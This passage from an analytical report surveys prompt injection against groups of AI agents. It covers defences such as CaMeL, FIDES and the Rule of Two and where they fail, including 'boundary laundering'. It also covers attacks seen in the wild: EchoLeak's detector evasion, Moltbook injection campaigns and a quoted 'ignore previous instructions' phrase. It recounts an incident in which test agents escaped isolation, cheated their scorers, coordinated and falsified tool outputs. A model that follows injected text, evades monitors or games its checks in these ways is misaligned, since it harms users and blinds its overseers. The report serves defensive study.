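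An attacker who can't copy the victim's system gets little feedback. A company's agents may have private instructions, unusual tools or a filter that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker learns something only when an injection works, perhaps because a stolen file arrives. With only that yes-or-no signal, the attacker can do little more than guess, and an operator who notices the first theft can block the source before the attacker learns enough to improve the attack.

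### How much growth a better model can absorb

Suppose that attempts are independent. The reported improvements can then be converted into the number of extra exposures that would cancel them.

| Comparison | Attack success before | Attack success after | Growth in exposures that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | About 18 times |
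| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | About 3.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | About 2.8 times |

On OpenAI's internal figures, ten agents running the previous model and reading one injection each would have a 32% chance of at least one hijack. With 200 agents running Astra, the chance would be 34%. A company that switched to Astra and ran twenty times as many agents would therefore face about the same risk as before. On the Gray Swan figures, its risk would be higher.

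The improvement matters a great deal to an operator whose agents encounter injections only occasionally. In the earlier example of 200 agents and ten poisoned documents, reducing each injection's success rate from 1% to Opus 5's 0.2% lowers the chance of a hijack from 9.6% to about 2%. The group could then read five times as many documents before the risk returned to its old level. The results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that risk grows more slowly than this formula predicts once there are hundreds of attempts.

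The calculation is less reassuring when an attacker tests injections in advance, because the success rate of an average injection no longer applies. A more resistant model mainly lengthens the search for an injection that works. If one average attempt in 500 succeeds instead of one in 200, the search takes two and a half times as long, which probably won't stop an automated attacker. Extra attempts don't help against a design in which injected text can't change the agent's plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail.

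## Designs that limit what injected text can do

Some developers assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so their designs give up some tasks in exchange for security.

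### CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL adds provenance labels and a policy check before each action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Hartley, a printing firm, emailed this morning. Following the description of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*, the agent would work in four steps:

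1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program: find this morning's email from Hartley, extract the amount and the account number, and pay that amount into that account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. The interpreter stores both under variable names and copies the email's labels onto them. The planning model never sees the values.
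4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the instruction has no tools. A subtler attacker could write that Hartley's bank details have changed. The program would then follow its intended steps with the false account number, and only the policy could stop the payment.

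One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. It would stop the fraud, but it would also block payment of all legitimate invoices. A developer could instead take the account number from the user's saved payees and allow only the amount to come from the email. Money could then go only to a saved payee, although a false invoice could still make the user overpay.

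Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software maps the program's possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a policy. In the Hartley example, it could reject the first program before the agent opened any email, and return the path that breaks the policy so that the planning model could write a better program. Because the software simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

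CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, a property known as control-flow integrity, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is true. If the program has a branch, such as paying an invoice immediately if it is overdue, an untrusted email can still determine which branch runs. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so an attacker who altered one could corrupt the plan.

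*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planning model has to write its whole program in advance. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model read results as it works, but removes permissions when it reads untrusted ones.

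FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and with a list of who may read it. When a model combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The software checks two rules before a tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the information that influenced the decision is trusted. It allows a message to go only to people who have permission to read its contents.

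Under these rules, an agent that reads one untrusted email can no longer make payments. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted results with variable names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool or have a second model, which has no tools, summarise its contents. It can also read the contents itself, but the restrictions then apply.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Adding policies reduced both counts to zero. The zero for FIDES excludes three attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes. The researchers judged such cases to be scoring errors or actions that their policies allowed, so zero means that no attack broke those policies.

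The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The policies reduced the number of tasks completed, and hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of that loss. Some of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other failures were intended, since the policies are designed to stop the agent from following instructions in untrusted data, and many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions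 in it.

The test also gave FIDES an advantage, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an injection through.

The guarantee covers direct flows of information. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls may still infer confidential information from those calls. An injection can also distort a summary without breaking either rule.

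### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including simpler ones for agents with limited jobs.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
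| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by variable name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Act through retrieved data, since the pattern targets hostile text in the request |

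A fixed plan protects less when the approved tools are powerful. An agent whose plan only allows finding and moving files could still find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

The researchers use ten case studies to judge how useful agents remain under these designs. A database agent that never sees its query results can't tell whether they answer the question. The researchers expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote.

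### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) challenges that expectation. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in, and the login may require a code sent by email. Both instructions come from untrusted text, but the agent has to follow them to finish the job. The benchmark has 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks, each of which requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful third-party instruction.

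Of the ten defences tested, the table covers those that restrict the agent's actions and gives the range of results across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% to 60% | 12% to 38% |
| Tool Filter (picks the tools at the start) | 2% to 8% | 0% to 4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions as the agent works) | 7% to 25% | 0% to 2% |
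| DRIFT (plans first, then checks departures from the plan) | 30% to 37% | 1% to 3% |

Every task in this benchmark requires a change of plan, so CaMeL, which fixes its program at the start, completed none of them. No attacks on it succeeded either, but this isn't evidence of security, because an agent that completes nothing gives an attacker little to hijack. The result also doesn't show how often CaMeL would fail in a real company, where some jobs are routine. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan, while Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 depend on what the agent reads. Nobody has published the corresponding share for a working company's agents.

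Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out the usual remedy for a blocked action. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. CaMeL also takes work to set up. *AutoDojo* did not test it on these tasks because each set of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

### One hundred reports and one untrusted page

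An interpreter that forbids payments to untrusted accounts applies that rule the same way after a thousand tokens or a million, unlike a guard prompt. At scale, however, this design leaves the agent less free to act.

Suppose an orchestrator merges reports from 100 subagents. Of these reports, 98 draw on company files that all 200 people in a department may read. One draws on a payroll file that only three of those people may read, and one draws on a public web page that nobody has checked.

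The web page makes the merged report untrusted, and the payroll file restricts it to three readers. The orchestrator therefore can't use the report to decide on a payment or any other consequential action, and it can send the report only to those three people. These limits apply even if the page is harmless, and the 98 ordinary reports don't relax them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem "label creep".

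With many sources, such a result is almost unavoidable. If each report has an independent 1% chance of containing something untrusted, 63% of merged reports will be untrusted. If the chance is 5%, more than 99% will be. The restrictions also follow the report into later assignments and stored notes. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, carries the labels from one request to the next. This blocks one way to delay an attack, but it also preserves the restrictions.

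The simplest way to limit the accumulation is to leave the reports unmerged. In FIDES, the orchestrator could read the 98 ordinary reports and keep the other two as variables without reading them. It could then act on the 98 and still attach the web report to a message as an appendix, but the web page could not influence its decisions.

If the decision does depend on the page, a typed output can limit how much the page influences it. The second model may return only a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. Costa and colleagues make the type part of the label, so a policy can let an untrusted yes or no influence a payment while refusing untrusted free text. In the earlier supplier example, a subagent that could return only a price could not have passed on the false demand for the contract.

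A typed answer can still be false, and the harm depends on how the orchestrator combines the answers. If it picks the lowest of 100 prices, one falsely low quote determines the result, but the same quote would barely change the median. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this kind of tamper-resistant calculation for combining many documents. Costa and colleagues left typed outputs out of their main experiment because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method works in practice.

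Some researchers would rather loosen the labels by working out which sources influenced an answer and ignoring the rest. That is risky with language models because, as Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent*, untrusted text can influence a model through a paraphrase, a decision or a stored memory, as well as through copied words. Their tool detected such influence better than FIDES did in 400 test scenarios, but it works offline, so it can help investigators afterwards but can't block an action as it happens.

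*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the labels to subagents more flexibly. The rules restrict which tools a subagent can call only after it reads untrusted data. An orchestrator could therefore let subagents do their trusted work first and open outside material last.

### Secure agents in an insecure group

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and using it to protect each agent in a group does not make the group secure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. A database agent fetched the applicants' records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

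The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, because neither planning model saw the records. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which contained the injection, in its message to a notification agent. That agent took the message to be its user's request, so its planning model treated the injection as a trusted instruction. The model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

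The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source can fail this way if agents can freely use tool results in the messages they send one another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the first part, which contains instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. The second part contains data under variable names, with the labels still attached.

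The team divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0.0%.

On these numbers, separate protection looks almost sufficient against AgentDojo's attacks, which were written for single agents. Every attack that got through used boundary laundering, and an attacker who targeted that weakness would probably succeed more often.

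On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for an orchestrator and four subagents, protecting each agent separately lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, separate protection lowered completion by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Better models may therefore lose less task completion under these designs. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output.

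Multi-CaMeL's guarantee comes from the interpreter and does not depend on the number of subagents, but its usefulness in a group of 100 is extrapolated from tests on a group of four. Those tests ran without any policies on data, so they did not measure label creep, which multi-CaMeL would carry in full from agent to agent. Because no tool result can shape an instruction, an orchestrator can't write a new kind of assignment in response to a subagent's findings, and companies want orchestrators in large part to do this.

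### The Rule of Two

Few developers will write an interpreter, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a rule they can apply on paper. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

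An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. An email assistant could obey the rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

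A group of agents can break the rule even if each agent follows it, as with the trifecta in the supplier example. In the job-applicant example, the database agent has only A and B, the notification agent has only B and C, and the orchestrator's only tools are those two agents. A developer who checked each agent's tools separately would approve all three.

The phrase "within a session" makes this mistake easier to make. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, and every new subagent starts with one. But the message that starts the subagent may already contain the injection. To apply the rule to a group, a developer would have to treat every message from an agent that had read untrustworthy input as untrustworthy too. The notification agent would then have all three properties and need supervision, and so would most agents that act on other agents' research.

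Meta also warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege, but some products leave such limits to the user. OpenClaw's subagents inherit nearly every tool. OpenClaw can run tool calls in an isolated container, but the security company Sophos notes that users have to switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation describes the container as an imperfect boundary.

### How much a person can approve

When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask a person to approve it. Some products ask routinely. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read by itself but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

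Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how to judge designs like CaMeL and FIDES. Researchers usually compare them with an undefended agent that acts without requesting approval, but a cautious company would make that agent request approval before every consequential action. Labels let the software request approval only when an action might break a policy.

Prudentia's developers counted the approvals that agents using o3-mini would need on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, leaving out tasks that the agent failed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, needed about 17. It completed 59% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24% for the agent without labels.

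Even the lowest figure would mean a lot of work for people overseeing a large group of agents. If 200 agents each did 50 such tasks a day, they would make about 1,700 requests at Prudentia's rate and about 5,000 at the rate of the agent without labels. At 30 seconds per request, people would spend about 14 hours a day answering requests with Prudentia and more than 40 with the agent without labels. These estimates are extrapolated from short simulated tasks.

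Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every hostile one, but no one reviewed the requests in their study. They also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. Even an attentive reviewer may miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection can hide stolen data in an outgoing email as characters that don't appear on the screen.

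Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, because the software then treats the email as trusted. When more actions depend on a source, endorsing it saves more approvals, but it also does more damage if the source contains an injection, because the agent can then follow the injected instruction without asking again.

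## What deployed systems and incident reports show

In every test described so far, a researcher chose how many injections the agents would encounter. Operators of live systems can't control that number and usually don't know it. The earlier exposure example assumed that one document in 1,000 was poisoned, and measuring the actual rate would require counts from live systems.

### Injections on the public web

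Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. A program first picked out pages containing known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place in the document, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were needed because most of the program's matches were harmless passages in research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

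Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the tone of the conversation. Some businesses tried to make AI assistants recommend them over their competitors. One site owner tried to deter agents by luring them to a page that streams endless text, which could waste an agent's time and perhaps fill its context window. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion command it gave as an example was unlikely to work, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

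In Google's scan of the open web for prompt injections, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals and no share of pages that could do harm, so the number may have risen from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of its snapshots. If a snapshot grew from 2 billion to 2.6 billion pages, for example, that alone could produce a 30% rise. The scan is good evidence that people are trying injections on the open web, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many poisoned pages an agent will read.

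A search for known phrases also misses attacks that look like ordinary content, such as the false requirement on the supplier's page. Common Crawl leaves out email, company files and most social media.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's scan with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. If Forcepoint is right, agents browsing different sites may encounter the same injection, and copies of one model could then fail together.

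### What security advisories count

OWASP's 2026 review of agent security lists catalogued vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, according to Help Net Security. Many of the predicted weaknesses therefore exist in products that people use.

The number of advisories is a poor measure of danger, though, and a popular product with 30 advisories may be safer than an obscure one with none. An advisory means that someone looked for a flaw, found one and published it. The count goes up when attackers become more active, but also when a vendor starts paying for bug reports or when more researchers take up the subject.

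EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker steal confidential data by emailing an employee. The email contained hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection detector would let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

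EchoLeak, the subject of a severe advisory, could in principle reach any organisation that used Copilot and accepted outside mail. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The attack targeted a single assistant and did not pass between agents.

OWASP's publications give different impressions of how often prompt injection causes harm. According to Help Net Security's headline on OWASP's agent review, prompt injection drives most security failures of agents in production. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten risks for language models if OWASP ranked them by number of incidents alone. The two OWASP publications may count different things, since an agent can do more damage than a chatbot. OWASP attributes the low number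 of incidents to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if attackers had simply found easier ways to break in.

### Attacks through the software supply chain

One easier way is to poison the software that agents run on. In March 2026, someone placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. Help Net Security reports that the compromised version was on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads.

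The malicious code ran as ordinary software, without relying on a model to follow instructions, so this was not a prompt injection, even though LiteLLM is part of many agent systems. Guard prompts, detectors and signed messages would not have stopped it. The number of downloads probably overstates the number of victims, since automated systems often download the same package many times. However, removing a package from the library only prevents new installations and leaves existing copies in place.

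Supply-chain attacks can also go through an agent's add-ons. OpenClaw's users extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions and code available from a site called ClawHub. Fortune (2026) cites a report that found 14 fake skills there within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the user's computer. One that reached the site's front page tricked people into pasting in a command, so the attacker didn't need to fool a model.

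Readers would learn little about how often models obey injected text from an incident count that groups all of these under "AI agent security." Buying an injection detector would not make a company safer from another attack like the LiteLLM one.

### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. A person connects an agent, often one running on OpenClaw, and the agent can then read, post, comment and vote. Thousands of agents there read text from strangers, and researchers could collect the posts and count the hostile ones.

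*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Simula Research Laboratory, 2026) covers 72 hours at the end of January. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-day archive. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 17 days; a language model classified each post, and a security expert then reviewed those it had flagged as malicious.

| Study | Posts or comments examined | What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
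|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simula's *Risk Assessment Report* | 22,614 | Injections aimed at AI readers | 506 | 2.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 | Prompt injections | About 590 | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 | Phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 5,105 | 1.1% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 | Malicious posts of all kinds | 3,378 | 1.5% |

The shares differ by a factor of almost 20, and much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Zhang and colleagues searched for keywords and used their labels loosely. Their main example of a prompt injection is a post with code for exploiting a flaw in Moltbook's voting system. They put a much clearer example, a hidden instruction to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and a username, in another category. Some of their 5,105 phrases may also come from posts that warn or joke about injections.

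10a Labs reports that 18.28% of posts were harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery and appeals to fear and that 10a Labs says may be too broad. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another study's figure of 18.4%, but that is the share of posts that urge readers to act. The two figures don't confirm each other, because harmless installation instructions also urge readers to act.

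Even the 1.5% of posts that 10a Labs classed as malicious included financial scams and false predictions about the collapse of civilisation. Yet that category may leave out the largest injection campaign in the data. Two accounts, probably run by one person, published 1,884 posts with a fake system message that told agents to upvote and follow. When 10a Labs grouped the malicious posts by content, the largest group was a trading scam with about 200 posts, or roughly 6% of the malicious posts. A campaign of 1,884 similar posts should have formed a much larger group, so the classifier probably put most of them in a different category.

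That operator published 1,018 of the posts in a single minute. An agent fetching the newest posts at that moment would have read little else, though an hour earlier it would have seen none of them. A share averaged over 17 days is therefore a poor guide to what any one agent read, and a single person can change it within minutes. A few days later, Moltbook introduced a test to keep out automated posting, although 10a Labs notes that a person or a language model can get past it.

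The number of agents is also unclear. Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million on its homepage, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but 10a Labs found posts from only about 39,500 accounts. Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate who was writing them. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a fixed schedule, so an agent left to itself posts at regular intervals. By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous, and 54.8% showed signs of human influence.

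A hostile post has the same effect on an agent that reads it whether a person or another agent wrote it. The source matters a great deal for understanding how injections spread, but it is hard to determine, because a person who posts the same attack through 50 accounts leaves nearly the same record as an injection that has copied itself through 50 agents.

### Whether the agents acted on the posts

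10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to, not whether it compromised them. Zhang and colleagues examined replies to posts they had flagged as attacks. They classed 4.9% of the replies as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17% as philosophical discussion of the post. These replies don't reliably show what the agents did, because an agent can write an agreeable comment and do nothing, or run a command without commenting.

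They also found that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts, and concluded that Moltbook's ranking rewards attacks. But four posts, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The archive contains only 27,269 agents, and the post about the voting flaw explained how to cast many votes at once, so the scores may reflect vote-rigging more than persuasion.

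Better evidence comes from an experiment on the live network, Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are easy to manipulate. Its earlier *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* described Moltbook posts that seemed designed to target other agents. For the experiment, Zenity's researchers published their own posts and counted how many agents followed a harmless link to their website.

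The researchers first tested draft posts in a laboratory, on agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped posts that looked like spam. They responded better to posts that told a story, raised an open question or discussed how agents are configured. On Moltbook itself, the researchers used several accounts to publish varied posts about a supposed "agent mesh", and had the accounts upvote one another.

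In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. That is strong evidence that a stranger's post can get many agents with different owners to open a link. But opening a link is a mild action that many owners would expect of their agents, and an agent that opened this one might still have refused to run a program or hand over a password. The laboratory results suggest that cruder requests would have succeeded less often, at least with capable models. Zenity also doesn't report how many agents read the posts, so the success rate is unknown. It would be about half if 2,000 agents read them and about 1% if 100,000 did.

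Moltbook's defences had mixed effects. Moltbook limited how often an account could post, and the researchers got around this by opening more accounts. It also suspended accounts that repeated a post, which forced the researchers to vary their wording. As the earlier Opus 4.5 example showed, varied wording can help an attacker.

The worst obstacle was other people's spam. By default, agents check Moltbook every 30 minutes and fetch the 15 newest posts. Zenity's posts stayed in the newest 15 for less than a minute at the busiest times and for five to ten minutes at other times. If agents check at random moments, a post that stays there for one minute reaches about 3% of them, and one that stays for ten minutes reaches about 33%.

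These figures allow a rough estimate of whether an injection could have spread by itself. If there were 1,000 active agents and every compromised agent republished the injection once, each copy would have between 33 and 333 readers. The reproduction number would pass one if only about 3% of readers were compromised and republished the text at the low end of that range, or 0.3% at the high end. This estimate extrapolates from one team's account of the site, and none of these studies reports such an outbreak.

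Of the Moltbook cases, Zenity's campaign comes closest to a confirmed relay between agents with different owners. Zenity saw the first step, in which other agents began to publish their own variations of its posts, and it links to three examples. But it doesn't say how many agents did this or whether their versions kept the link, and agents that repeat a popular idea without its instruction pass on nothing harmful.

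Injections probably spread less through comment threads than through the feeds. Zhang and colleagues found that 89% of comments replied directly to a post, and only about one in 1,000 was two or more levels further down. Posts at the top of the "Hot" feed sometimes stayed there for more than 17 days, and agents reread them each time they checked the feed. An injection in one of those posts would have worked like a poisoned shared file that every agent reads.

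### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, involved far more agents than any of the tests with written injections. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when they broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

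METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' messages. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some were unintentionally given exercises that were impossible to solve. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat the program that scored them, and one of them set up a message board.

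Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files in five days. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a joint project to find out how the scoring program worked, and about 700 agents took part.

No outsider had planted instructions for these agents, so the incident doesn't show how often injections succeed, and 700 out of 1,200 (58%) is not an attack success rate. The agents came to the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and most of the activity came from a single model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% took part in the discussion.

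The incident does show how much unchecked text agents may exchange, and how readily these agents took instructions from one another. One agent became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Some agents agreed to end their runs early to gather information for the group, although doing so risked failing their own exercise.

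The coordinator had no authority over the other agents, and they had no way to know that its messages were safe to follow. A hostile outsider who could write to that board might have been able to direct many of the agents. Nobody has tested this, and they might have been more suspicious of requests that didn't help them with their exercises.

The design did not list every connection, as with the two test environments that turned out to share a network. According to the design, OpenAI's agents had no links and a reproduction number of zero, but the board worked like a shared file for every agent that found it.

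Beginning on July 12, activity on the board fell sharply as many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators don't know why so many runs stopped at the same time. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

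The totals cover only part of what happened. Greenblatt notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13. Both were outside the scope of the investigation.

### Why incident data mislead

The public knows this much about the Hugging Face incident because the victim noticed and disclosed the attack, and because OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but the investigators say they mention any cuts that were important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge being aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A company that finds a similar problem before outsiders do may never disclose it.

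Many successful injections probably also go unnoticed, because a hijacked agent often still completes the user's task and, as in AE Studio's forum test, seldom reports what else it did unless asked. An operator can check the logs, but these may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. These were small tests and easy to spot, but an agent that had perfected the method could have hidden more. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

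Failed attacks are even less visible, since nobody publishes an advisory when an agent ignores a hidden instruction. Ten reported thefts could result from 1,000 attempts or from ten million. Those success rates differ by a factor of 10,000, and an operator would need to respond to them very differently. Missing failures make agents look easier to hijack than they are, although successful attacks that stay hidden also make injection look rarer than it is.

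Some operators could measure how often injected instructions succeed on deployed agents. Moltbook's servers deliver each post to the agents that request it, so its operator could record how many agents received a given post. The operator could then publish a harmless test instruction, like the one that asked for "PINEAPPLE", and divide the number of agents that obeyed by the number that received it. This would give the success rate of that one instruction across thousands of real agents, running with the models and settings their owners chose.
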